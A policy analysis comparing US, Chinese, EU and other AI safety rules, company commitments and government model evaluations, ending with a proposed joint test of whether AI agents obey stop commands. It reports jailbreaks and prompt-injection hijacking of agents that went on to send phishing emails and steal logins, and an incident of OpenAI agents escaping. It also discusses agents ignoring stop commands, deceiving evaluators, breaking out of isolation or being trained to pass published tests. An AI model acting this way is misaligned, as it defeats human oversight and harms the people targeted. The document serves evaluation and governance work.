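If the model were trained with a quarter of the computation, or 5 × 10^25 operations, the company would owe California no safety framework and South Korea no risk assessment. The EU's duties would still apply, since the model's computation would be five times the European threshold, and China's duties would stay the same.

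A company could draw much of the remaining paperwork from a single document, most usefully a report on tests for dangerous capabilities and loss of control. The report would describe each test, the attempts to break the model's protections, the results and what the company did about them. The company should probably write it to European specifications, because the EU's requirements on method are the most detailed.

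The full version of the report would go to the AI Office in Brussels. A summary would supply the risk assessments that California requires at release and that New York will require once its law takes effect. In South Korea, the report could serve as evidence of the assessment under Article 32. According to Bae, Kim & Lee's *Publication of Draft Public Notices and Guidelines* (2025), the ministry's draft safety guidelines referred to EU and American standards to make such alignment easier. South Korean researchers 최, 송 and colleagues also translate and explain the EU's Code for Korean readers in *유럽연합 인공지능법 범용인공지능모델(GPAI) 실천강령 안내서*. From 2028, the auditor in Illinois could begin with the same report.

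The company would need a public and a private version of the report, because California requires publication while the EU must keep trade secrets in it confidential. Results from the classified cyber benchmarks under Trump's June order would presumably have to be left out of both. None of these authorities has promised to accept another's conclusions, so each would judge the same evidence separately.

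The report would be of little use to the Chinese regulator, whose content test covers neither dangerous capabilities nor loss of control. The company would have to run a second set of tests, largely in Chinese. The report on those tests would interest almost nobody outside China, though a few of the questions on discrimination might help with South Korea's concern for basic rights.

Labelling is the only duty for which the same work could also meet China's rules. An image with a visible notice and a hidden mark would meet the core of the requirement in every market, though engineers would still have to adjust the format for each.

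### The 2024 study and its missing American half

Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) reached a more hopeful view of the overlap between the United States and China, in large part because of their method.

The study used government documents from the Digital Policy Alert database and a report by Concordia AI, along with company papers. Researchers who knew both languages read the originals line by line and tagged each relevant passage with categories adapted from AGORA, Georgetown University's taxonomy of AI rules. A passage could receive one tag for the risk it named and another for the method of governance. An editor then checked samples. Reading the originals avoids many errors that translations introduce, but the tags only show what a document discusses and not what it requires anyone to do.

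Besides transparency and reliability, the study found strong overlap on using AI to improve safety and on consulting a wide range of people about how to govern AI. These four subjects are the easiest to agree on, and none of them concerns what a developer must do about weapons, hacking or loss of control.

The US government has since revoked at least one of the 14 American documents, Biden's executive order. The paper does not list all 14, so an exact count is impossible. A count would also understate the loss of evidence, because the order was a major source of the American passages.

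Losing the order also affects some findings more than others. The two strong overlaps on risk (transparency and reliability) relied on NIST's voluntary framework, which still exists. The two strong overlaps on governance relied largely on the order, as did much of the American side of the moderate overlaps on evaluations, adversarial testing and registration. For models trained on biological sequences, the order had set a reporting threshold of 10^23 operations, one-thousandth of its general threshold. None of the frontier laws in the table has a similar lower threshold, so a specialised biology model can now fall below every computation threshold.

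Other comparisons have not filled the gap. In 2024 Giardini and Fritz, whom Siddiqui and colleagues cite, found common ground on discrimination and cybersecurity, but also that the United States relied on prohibitions where China used licensing. In November 2026 김 compared current law in the EU, California, New York and South Korea, but not China, and found them all moving from self-regulation towards legal duties. Australia plans to join them with independent evaluations, compulsory incident reports and a new regulator, though it has yet to set the thresholds or the dates.

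One could still defend the 2024 approach by arguing that shared language comes first and duties follow. The Bletchley Declaration, from the AI summit that Britain hosted in November 2023, allows a rough check because the United States, China, the EU and South Korea all signed it. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* quotes the declaration's warning about risks from "potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control". The table has rows corresponding to both risks.

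Three years later, the EU and South Korea have binding laws that cover those risks in general terms. The American federal government has an accord with six companies and a voluntary review of cyber capabilities, while China has guidance and is drafting a mandatory standard. Signing the same sentence has so far been a poor guide to what a government would go on to require, though China's new standard or a federal law in the next Congress could still prove the optimists right.

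## Checking what companies promise and how their models behave

AI developers in the United States and China could take the same precautions even though their governments require different ones. Most of the leading companies have signed safety promises, and outside testers have compared some of their models. The American and Chinese promises both cover testing and disclosure, but only the set the big American developers signed includes a promise to stop. In the best-known comparison, DeepSeek's models were far easier to misuse than American ones, but that test is more than a year old and a US government body ran it.

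### The Seoul commitments and the Chinese commitments

In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The list in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) includes Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) reports that Zhipu, now known as Z.ai, was the only Chinese signatory, although the organisers had approached others. Two more Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.AI, signed in February 2025 (MLex, 2025), so three of the 20 signatories were then Chinese.

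By then 17 Chinese companies had signed their own Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments, in December 2024, through the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance. China's industry ministry guides this consortium. The signatories in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024) include DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and the three companies that also signed the Seoul text. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, was not among the first signatories of either document.

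| Subject | Seoul commitments | Chinese commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Internal and external, for "severe and novel threats" | Before a release or update, by specialists |
| Thresholds | The company defines when a severe risk becomes intolerable and explains how it decided | The company defines "realistic safety risk baselines" |
| Stopping | No development or deployment if the company cannot keep risks below its threshold | Not mentioned |
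| Security | Protection of unreleased model weights, including against insiders | Protection of training data, user data and infrastructure |
| Open-source models | Not mentioned | "Appropriate safety measures" |
| Disclosure | A published safety framework; each model's capabilities and limits; more detail for governments | Safety measures; each model's capabilities, limits and potential risks |

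Singer and AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* both describe a strong resemblance between the two documents. The documents do cover the same subjects, but the details differ more than the headings suggest. Singer describes both sets of companies as promising red-teaming to find severe threats, but the English text of the Chinese commitments does not mention severe threats. It calls for companies to focus on a large model's understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and on its performance in fields such as healthcare, finance and law. A company could keep that promise by thoroughly testing whether its model gives safe medical advice, without ever asking it about nerve agents.

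The promise to stop is the biggest difference. The UK government featured it prominently in its press release and stressed that it covered a company from China. The Chinese commitments don't say what a company should do when a model exceeds its risk baseline. Singer suggests that Beijing might find red lines too restrictive while it is relying on AI for economic growth and trying to move past an earlier crackdown on technology companies.

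Neither document mentions biological weapons or cyberattacks by AI. The Seoul text lets each company decide which risks are severe, and the Chinese text addresses loss of control only indirectly, through a promise to research "uncontrollable elements" in applications such as AI agents. Because the documents have no specific risk in common, they don't reach even "shared wording" on the scale for comparing guardrails.

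Either set could still become law. Singer notes that recommendations from the same Chinese alliance in 2019 and 2020 became the basis for binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. California's SB 53 already requires much of what the Seoul signatories had promised voluntarily.

### Who publishes a framework

The Seoul signatories were supposed to publish their frameworks by the next AI summit, in Paris in February 2025. In the December 2025 edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with a published policy, nine of them American and none Chinese. According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, the signatories without one included all three Chinese companies, but also Inflection AI from the United States and Mistral from France.

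DeepSeek and Alibaba did not sign the Seoul commitments, so they have broken no promise by not publishing a framework. Chinese researchers at Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI have written a framework for managing frontier risks that shows what a company's might contain, but it does not commit any company to following it.

The most recent ratings to cover both countries are in the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Seven outside experts, one of them based in Beijing, graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. The table leaves out Mistral, which came last.

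| Developer | Published framework | Risk assessment | Current harms | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | C+ | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | C+ | C | C |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | C+ | C | C |
| Meta | Yes | D+ | D- | D+ |
| Z.ai | No | F | C- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | F | C- | D- |
| xAI | Yes | D- | F | F |
| DeepSeek | No | F | D- | F |

Two of the Chinese companies, Z.ai and Alibaba, finished above the American company xAI overall. They also beat Meta, another American company, on current harms, a category that includes benchmarks of how safely models answer, along with watermarking, privacy and military use. The three Chinese companies did worst on risk assessment, which covers tests for dangerous capabilities, and all of them failed it.

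The overall grades could make a company that tests carefully but avoids public pledges look worse than it is, because companies could gain credit for signing the Seoul commitments, endorsing a 2025 statement on superintelligence and answering the institute's questionnaire. Z.ai was the only Chinese company that answered the questionnaire.

The reviewers also gave Chinese companies limited credit for doing what the law requires. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), they commended several practices that Chinese regulation mandates, such as content labelling and incident reporting. In 2026 the institute wrote that the ratings of Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek largely reflected the regulatory environment and not "independent safety leadership". Discounting legal compliance is a reasonable way to judge a company's character, but a comparison of guardrails should give more weight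 to precautions that a regulator can enforce than to those that a company can drop.

The institute found that four American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a red line. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interprets this as the voluntary system eroding before governments have a durable replacement. The Seoul text allows signatories to change their approach if they explain why. California's law does not prevent such a retreat either, because each company writes its own framework.

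American and Chinese companies are therefore closer in their positions on stopping than they were in 2024, but only because the American companies have backed away from a promise to stop that most Chinese companies never made.

### Who reports test results

A test report published with a model is better evidence of what a company did than a framework, which describes what it plans to do. American developers have a better record of publishing these reports than Chinese developers, though not a complete one. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports for some of their major launches, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found "gaping holes" in xAI's evaluations, which had no results on whether a model could carry out AI research.

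The Indian Express article also reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis looked at 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. The firm found safety results for 31 of them, only nine of which had results by launch. It did not count general statements that a model had undergone safety training.

The 3.6 percent figure is of limited use because SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American companies and the 857 releases probably include many models too small or old to be dangerous. A more useful finding is that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests covering cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks together.

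Chinese companies may test more than they publish. DeepSeek says it carries out safety assessments and red-teaming throughout development, according to Mint's *As US giants OpenAI and Anthropic warn about risks*. DeepSeek also recommends limiting agents' permissions and requiring human approval for significant operations. But when a company publishes no test results, outsiders cannot tell whether it has done any testing. Moonshot had to review its safeguards after researchers got its Kimi models to explain how to carry out assassinations and make biological weapons, which suggests any tests it had done were not enough.

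### What the US government found

CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, has published at least four assessments of Chinese models. It carried out the latest with Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

| Date | Chinese models | American models | What the testers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 (published) | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss; Anthropic's Opus 4 | Capability, cost, resistance to attack, censorship |
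| November 2025 | Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking | GPT-5, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | Capability, censorship |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 | Capability, cost |
| July 2026 | Moonshot's Kimi K3 | The most cyber-capable American models | Cyber capability, with a finding on K3's safeguards |

Only the first of these compared how well the two countries' models resist misuse. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, testers made openly malicious requests using a common jailbreak, a technique for getting a model to answer requests it was trained to refuse. DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, complied with 94 percent of the requests, while the American models complied with 8 percent.

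The testers also tried to hijack agents by planting instructions in material the agents would read during their work, such as an email. Agents running on R1-0528 were 12 times more likely to follow these instructions than those running on leading American models. In a simulation, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. NIST's summary gives only the ratio, which could mean rates of 60 percent and 5 percent, or of 12 percent and 1 percent. Those would be quite different risks for a business choosing a model.

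Kimi K2 Thinking showed the effect of a guardrail that Chinese law does require. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* reports that the model agreed with about 26 percent of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when questioned in Chinese, but 7 percent when questioned in English. CAISI counted this as censorship. A Chinese regulator might count some of the same answers as safe, so a model that improved on one country's test could do worse on the other's.

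NIST's later *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* estimated that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier, based on nine benchmarks in fields from mathematics to hacking. The estimate helps in judging how soon a Chinese model might become dangerous, but the evaluation did not cover safeguards, so it does not show whether DeepSeek has fixed the weaknesses that CAISI found in 2025.

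### Are CAISI's comparisons fair?

The US government has an interest in the outcome of these tests. When CAISI published its DeepSeek results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called them an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said that "American AI dominates". CAISI also examined price, performance and political bias in the same study, so the safety findings appeared as part of a case for buying American AI.

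CAISI can defend its capability findings well. It chose its overall set of benchmarks for V4 Pro before it saw the results, included some that were not public, and reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check for errors in its setup. DeepSeek's technical paper also put V4 three to six months behind the best models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. CAISI and DeepSeek therefore agree that V4 is behind, and their estimates of the gap differ by a few months.

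The 94 percent figure has no such check, and the way CAISI ran the models may have affected it. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that CAISI ran the models from their weights on its own machines instead of using the developers' online services. CAISI can't have done this with GPT-5 or Opus 4, because their developers don't publish the weights. DeepSeek's models may therefore have lacked filters that its online service would have added, while the closed American models may have kept their developers' filters.

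That would explain only part of the gap if the jailbreak test included gpt-oss. OpenAI publishes the weights of gpt-oss, so CAISI could have run it the same way as DeepSeek's models. TechRepublic reports that the American models' compliance rates ranged from 5 to 12 percent. If that range includes gpt-oss, an American open-weight model resisted the jailbreak far better than DeepSeek's models did.

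By contrast, Holistic AI, a vendor, found that one Chinese model matched or beat Claude and GPT models on safety, according to TechRepublic's *The Chinese AI Surge*. Both findings can be true because the testers used different models and methods. CAISI's result is strong evidence that particular DeepSeek models were easy to jailbreak in 2025, but it is weak evidence about Chinese models in general and even weaker evidence about those on the market now.

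### The British-American test of Kimi K3

UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 soon after its release on 16 July 2026. They reported their results a week later in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), shortly before Moonshot planned to publish the weights.

One task was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 computers, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most cyber-capable American models and 11 for Z.ai's GLM-5.2, previously the most cyber-capable open-weight model. K3 finished the attack in one of its ten attempts, and the two best American models finished it in six and seven of theirs.

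The testers also asked the models to turn 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser into working attacks. The most serious result is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take over the target. The best American models achieved it on an average of 20 flaws, while K3 did not achieve it on any.

The testers switched off the closed American models' system-level safeguards, which are on in the public versions, to see what the models could do at their most capable. K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The test therefore compares the models' hacking skill and does not measure how often a member of the public would get the same help from an American model. The results were preliminary, and the simulated network had no defenders or alarms.

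British participation makes the test harder to dismiss as American marketing, though Britain is hardly neutral between the two countries. The testers also reported that the American models were more dangerous than the Chinese ones once their safeguards were off, a result unfavorable to the United States.

### Tests from China

Chinese researchers have also compared Chinese and Western models. Shanghai AI Laboratory assessed about 20 of them in a roughly 100-page study, and its findings resembled those of Western laboratories, according to the newsletter Import AI. Concordia AI began regular monitoring in 2025. It tracks models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, for cyber, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* introduces its first report.

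Concordia's list is much closer to the dangers in California's law and the EU's Code of Practice than to the 31 risks in China's filing test. People in China evidently know how to test for these risks, and some already do. These testers have no authority to make a developer act on the results, so their work cannot count as a Chinese guardrail. But it makes it harder to argue that a common set of tests would have to come from the United States.

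### When users can remove the safeguards

The developer of a closed model such as GPT-5 trains it to refuse dangerous requests and can also run filters on its own servers that block requests or answers. If somebody gets past these protections, the developer can change the filters or close that person's account.

Somebody who downloads an open-weight model gets only the first layer of safeguards, and further training can remove it. The developer cannot recall the copies or see how people use them. A good score on a refusal test therefore applies to the model as released, but perhaps not to a modified version that someone posts a week later. It is more important to know what the model can do once its safeguards are gone.

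The American models were better at hacking than K3 in tests with their filters off, but the public cannot switch those filters off. Once Moonshot publishes K3's weights, anyone with enough computing power can run the model without supervision. K3 could therefore give a criminal more practical help than the more capable American models.

A low success rate is also less reassuring when an attacker can keep trying. If K3 has a one in ten chance of completing the simulated attack, and each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one success is about 65 percent in ten attempts and 88 percent in twenty. One success in ten attempts is too little data to estimate the rate precisely, and a real company might notice the first few failures. But nobody could cut off an attacker's access to the model if he were running it on his own computers.

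The companies' promises barely address this problem. The Seoul signatories agreed to guard "unreleased" weights, which does not cover weights a company chooses to release. The Chinese signatories promised appropriate measures for open-source projects but did not specify what those measures would be.

Open weights also help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to analyse the July break-in by OpenAI's agents because more restricted American models had proved less useful, according to a Reuters report in The Tribune, an Indian newspaper. A ban on publishing weights would take away such tools. In practice, it would also mostly affect Chinese developers, so Beijing would be unlikely to accept it.

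The capability gap gives both governments some time, but not much. If Chinese open-weight models stay about eight months behind American models, a capability that American companies restrict with filters in December 2026 could be free to download by August 2027. The same duty to test safeguards would then protect people less from an open-weight model than from a closed one, even if both passed, because users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards. To have the same effect on both, a shared rule would also have to require developers to test open-weight models with the safeguards removed before publishing the weights.

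## Choosing subjects for the talks and exchanging testing methods

The United States and China have agreed to discuss the risks and benefits of AI, a subject so broad that each delegation could arrive with its own agenda. That happened in Geneva in 2024. Singer, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, writes that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks in detail, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted Washington to lift its export controls. A narrower subject would make it easier for both governments to send people who can discuss the same thing.

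### What makes a subject workable

For a subject to be workable, both countries must stand to lose if things go wrong, discussing it must reveal little of military or commercial value, and officials must be able to see whether they are making progress.

The first two have a Cold War precedent. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) explain in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that this was possible because both sides clearly gained from preventing an accident, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons.

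Chip exports fail the first criterion because each side expects to lose what the other gains. Singer argues that Washington should do as it did in 2024 and reject any deal that eases chip controls in return for Chinese safety commitments.

The third criterion excludes some very important subjects. The Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing (Tsinghua CISS) wants the two countries to see themselves as "co-risk bearers". It also suggests a dialogue on how AI is changing work and the relations between labour and capital. Both societies face that problem, but after a year of talks nobody would be able to tell whether they had helped.

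Qi Haotian (2025), of Peking University, makes a related distinction in *超越二元论*, sorting AI relations between countries by how high a risk is and how easy it is to identify. Technical faults tend to be easy to identify, while complex interactions and slow, indirect effects are not. Qi adds that countries which disagree about the level of a risk will also differ in how willing they are to cooperate on it. So a danger that only one government believes in fails the first criterion in practice, even if it is real.

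### What rivals risk by cooperating

Bucknall and colleagues, a group of 22 researchers at Western institutions, describe four ways in which joint work on AI safety could backfire.

Safety research can make AI more capable in general. Training models on people's ratings of their answers, for example, improved both their safety and their performance. Joint research may also help one country more than the other, which will worry the country that is ahead. It may expose secrets from other fields, since researchers need to know a country's digital infrastructure well to estimate what an AI cyberattack could do to it. Finally, a partner could use its access for sabotage, for instance by hiding a backdoor in joint software.

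The group then rated four areas of work against these dangers.

| Area | Advances AI in general | Helps the rival catch up | Exposes secrets | Gives an opening for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
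| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Verification here means ways of confirming a claim about an AI system, such as how much computation its developer used. Protocols are written procedures and best practices, and infrastructure means shared software or computing power. The researchers conclude that cooperation is easier on verification and protocols, though they do not advise against cooperating in the other two areas.

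These ratings are the researchers' judgements, and they cover only the dangers of cooperating, not the benefits. Protocols score so well partly because of how the group defines them. A protocol that only records what both sides already know can hardly give away a secret, but it also can't teach either side much. The word "minimal" may also understate the political risk of protocols. The paper notes that states and companies have used international standard-setting to advance their own interests, although it treats Chinese misuse of the process as the exception.

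A Chinese team might have rated evaluations differently. The US commerce secretary presented the American test of DeepSeek as a contest with "adversary AI", so a Chinese laboratory could reasonably worry that the US government would use shared results against it in the market.

Bessent and Singer both want to discuss evaluations, one of the two harder areas. The conflict is smaller than it looks, because an agreement on how to describe, score and report a test is itself a protocol. Most of the extra danger comes from specialist knowledge about weapons and hacking, from giving a rival access to a model, and from elicitation, the techniques testers use to get the best performance out of a model. Elicitation techniques can be valuable in themselves. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and some developers later built the instruction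 into their products. The two governments could leave specialist knowledge, model access and elicitation out of an exchange and still have plenty to discuss.

### Four subjects compared

In September, Bessent said the talks could cover uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. In November, he added testing before release. A fourth possible subject is the protection of model weights, which Bucknall and colleagues discuss under protocols.

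| Subject | Would both lose? | What would the talks reveal? | Could officials see progress? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping dangerous capabilities from non-state actors | Yes | A lot about weapons, less about safeguards | With difficulty |
| Uncontrolled agents | Yes, if both believe in the danger | Little, for simple tests | Yes |
| Testing before release | Depends on the danger tested | Depends on the danger tested | Yes |
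| Protection of model weights | Yes, if criminals steal them | Possibly each side's defences | Partly |

The first subject has the clearest shared interest because terrorists and criminals threaten both countries. Chinese proposals have also long included it. After Biden and Xi agreed in 2023 to start talks on AI, Tsinghua researchers recommended discussing the use of AI against crime and terrorism as one of the more fruitful subjects, according to CSIS's *What Topics Can Be Discussed in the China-U.S. Artificial Intelligence Dialogue*. Success is hard to measure, however, because it consists of attacks that do not happen. The subject would also lead quickly to open-weight models, where Chinese companies have more to lose commercially than American ones.

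An escaped agent can damage computers in either country, whoever built it. Before the September talks, the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank in Washington, urged the two governments to seriously discuss losing control of frontier models. China now has matching language in the new version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which Zheng Youde (2026) describes in *防范AI“失控”，中美如何合作*, a commentary for the business outlet Yicai. The framework lists behaviours that testers can look for: a model that obtains resources without permission, gets around safety protections, deceives its evaluators or breaks out of isolation.

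Neither government is fully convinced of the danger, however. Trump dismisses the most extreme warnings, and Zheng suspects that American companies may partly be using talk of safety to strengthen their competitive position. But Zheng also treats the July escape of OpenAI's agents as an established fact that calls for stronger controls. That is enough common ground for a test, because both governments can want agents to stop when told to without agreeing that AI threatens humanity.

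Testing before release is a method, and its sensitivity depends on the danger being tested. It works best combined with one of the other subjects.

Weight protection is a difficult subject for the talks because either government might want to steal the other's best model, and a detailed discussion of defences would help it do so. Bucknall and colleagues think countries could write common technical standards for securing weights while each company keeps its own measures secret, and they cite international cryptography standards as a precedent. A general standard of this kind, aimed at stopping criminals, may be possible later.

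Uncontrolled agents are the best of the four subjects to start with, and testing should be the method. Tsinghua CISS has proposed organising the dialogue around misuse by non-state actors, malfunctions of advanced systems and systemic risks. Bessent's two September subjects fall under the first two, so a Chinese delegation should at least find them familiar.

### Red lines or response levels

The governments would still have to decide what to do about a bad test result. Chinese and Western experts have proposed two different answers.

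In March 2024, leading AI researchers from China and the West met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of unofficial meetings. Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’* reports that they agreed on "red lines" that AI must never cross and compared the cooperation they wanted with the efforts that helped avert nuclear war. Under their statement, no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek undue power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on its own, or mislead its developers and regulators about its ability to do any of this.

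Liu Chong of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a foreign policy think tank in Beijing, proposes common terms for risks and a set of response levels instead of one fixed red line. The two countries would first agree on what to call a problem and how serious it is, and could then match their response to its seriousness.

Suppose a developer finds that an agent sometimes keeps working after a command to stop. Under a fixed line against disobedient agents, officials would have to decide whether this is a violation. If it is, a delay in stopping and a deliberate evasion would be equally forbidden. With response levels, a delay of a few seconds might only require the developer to record the fault. Repeated disobedience might require the developer to hold back the release until it fixed the problem, and an agent that kept working outside the test environment might require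 a warning to the other government.

Levels suit diplomacy better because they let a government admit a small problem without admitting a scandal. They also fit Framework 3.0, which grades risks by a system's use, intelligence and scale. Beijing may find them easier to accept partly because Chinese companies' safety commitments contain risk baselines but no promise to stop.

The case for a fixed line is strongest for the worst dangers. According to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, the AI scientist Yi Zeng said on a panel with Senator Bernie Sanders that nobody has a practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough to avoid catastrophe. If he is right, no response would be adequate once such a system existed, so the only useful rule would be not to build it. A government could also use levels to avoid ever saying no, by moving each new problem down a level.

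The two approaches can be combined if the highest level is a red line. Both depend on measurement. The ban on helping people build weapons needs a test of how much help is too much, and a scale of disobedience needs an agreed way to measure it.

Some work on common terms already exists. According to the Chinese edition of Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), Tsinghua CISS and the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, have held 14 unofficial dialogues on AI and international security since October 2019, and each side has published three reports on AI terminology. American participants in other unofficial talks tried out ideas in Shanghai and Beijing before the May summit, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Ahead of Beijing*.

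Unofficial groups can discuss awkward questions because they do not commit their governments, but this also means their agreements are not binding. Official negotiators could save time by starting from the existing glossaries and discussing only the entries that differ.

### How a testing exchange would work

Singer compares testing an AI model with crash-testing a car, although a model can change after release as developers update it and users discover new capabilities. He would begin the exchanges with how to organise red teams. He would not let either country explain how it prompts models to disclose sensitive data, or share specialist knowledge in fields such as biology. He also wants the US government to consult AI developers about what might reveal trade secrets, while remembering that the developers have their own interests.

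Zheng proposes similar limits from the Chinese side, excluding model weights, trade secrets and sensitive training data. He also argues that each country has something to teach the other. China has experience with filing, standardised testing and labelling, while the United States is stronger in evaluating frontier models and researching ways to control them.

To test whether an agent obeys a stop command, testers from the two countries would first agree on what to measure, for example whether the agent takes any further action after the command arrives.

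They would then exchange descriptions of their tests. For example, an agent might have to sort a thousand files and receive the stop command at a random point. In half the attempts, its instructions might stress that the job is urgent, to see whether that makes it less likely to stop.

Laboratories may also score the same behaviour differently. If an agent told to stop finishes its current file first, one laboratory might count that as obedience and another as a failure, so the same model could get very different scores.

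Both sides would next run the test on the same two open-weight models, one American and one Chinese, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss and a DeepSeek model. Each country could download them and use its own computers, so nobody would have to give a rival access to an unreleased system. If the results differed by more than chance would explain, the difference would have to come from the testing.

A common reporting format would help to find that cause. It should include the exact version of the model, the tools available to it, whether its safeguards were on, the number of attempts and the number of failures. The number of attempts matters because a small test can easily miss a rare failure. Suppose an agent ignores one stop command in a hundred, and each attempt is independent. A laboratory that makes 50 attempts has about a 60 percent chance of seeing no failures, while one that makes 300 has only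 a 5 percent chance. The first laboratory could therefore honestly report no failures in a model that the second found to be faulty.

Once the results agree, each country can use the test on its own unreleased models and keep the scores private. The other side would know what the test measures but not how those models scored.

The testers could use existing software rather than build new software together. Bucknall and colleagues mention Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Project Moonshot (unrelated to the Chinese developer), which an international network of AI safety institutes used in a trial. The researchers think general tools like these probably reveal nothing sensitive.

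Developers may train their models to pass a published test. Bucknall and colleagues note that this could be a benefit for safety tests. But a model might learn to obey the published command and still ignore one with different wording. Each side should therefore keep some of its own variations of the test private.

### Why a biological test reveals more

Testing whether an agent stops when told to requires no secret knowledge. Anyone can write the task and grade it by checking whether the agent stopped. If China read the whole American test, it would learn little beyond how the Americans define obedience.

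To test whether a model could help someone make a dangerous pathogen, specialists have to write questions about the hardest steps and supply the correct answers. The questions show which steps the specialists think hold amateurs back, and the answers show how to get past them, so the test is partly a set of instructions. Even without the answers, someone training a model for this purpose could use precise scores to see which changes made it more dangerous.

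Only some cyber tests are safe to share. Testers can safely discuss an attack on a flaw that software companies have already fixed and most users have patched, but describing an unfixed flaw to a rival gives the rival a way to attack.

| Part of the test | Stop command | Cyberattack | Biological weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| General design | Share | Share | Share |
| Tasks or questions | Share most of them | Share only those with fixed flaws | Withhold |
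| Scoring | Share in full | Share the grades of success | Share the scale, withhold the answers |
| Reporting format | Share | Share | Share |
| Results for unreleased models | Optional | Withhold | Withhold |

The general design of a biological test is still worth sharing. A government could explain that it gives one group of volunteers a model and another group only a search engine, then compares how well the two groups do on a task. It could state the number of volunteers, their level of training and the time they had, without naming the task. The other country could then judge whether the method was sound.

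Stop-command tests measure only a small part of loss of control. An agent can obey every command and still break out of a test while nobody is watching. Exchanging escape tests would give away more, because agents escape by exploiting weaknesses in software, and a realistic escape test soon becomes a cyber test. The two countries could begin with the stop command and then decide, behaviour by behaviour, how far down the list in Framework 3.0 they are willing to go.

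### A draft agenda item

The dialogue needs institutions with technical knowledge to run it, as well as senior officials. CAISI, working under the Treasury, is the obvious choice for the United States. China has more than one candidate. One is the China AI Safety and Development Association, its counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) expect how the association handles domestic challenges and geopolitical tensions to shape discussions of frontier risks. TC260 is the better choice for this item because it writes standards, and China has begun drafting a mandatory standard on agent safety.

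The leaders could approve the following text at the G20 summit in Miami, or leave it to Bessent and He Lifeng.

| Agenda item | A common test of whether AI agents obey a command to stop |
|---|---|
| Purpose | To let each country understand and reproduce the other's results |
| Output | A public document of up to ten pages, in English and Chinese, with definitions, a test design, scoring rules and a reporting form; an annex with both countries' results for two open-weight models |
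| American owner | CAISI, reporting to the Treasury |
| Chinese owner | TC260, reporting to Vice-Premier He's office |
| Dates | Name the responsible officials by 31 January 2027; exchange drafts by 31 March; finish the tests by 31 May; publish by 30 June |
| What the sides share | Definitions, sample tasks, scoring rules, software settings, and numbers of attempts and failures |
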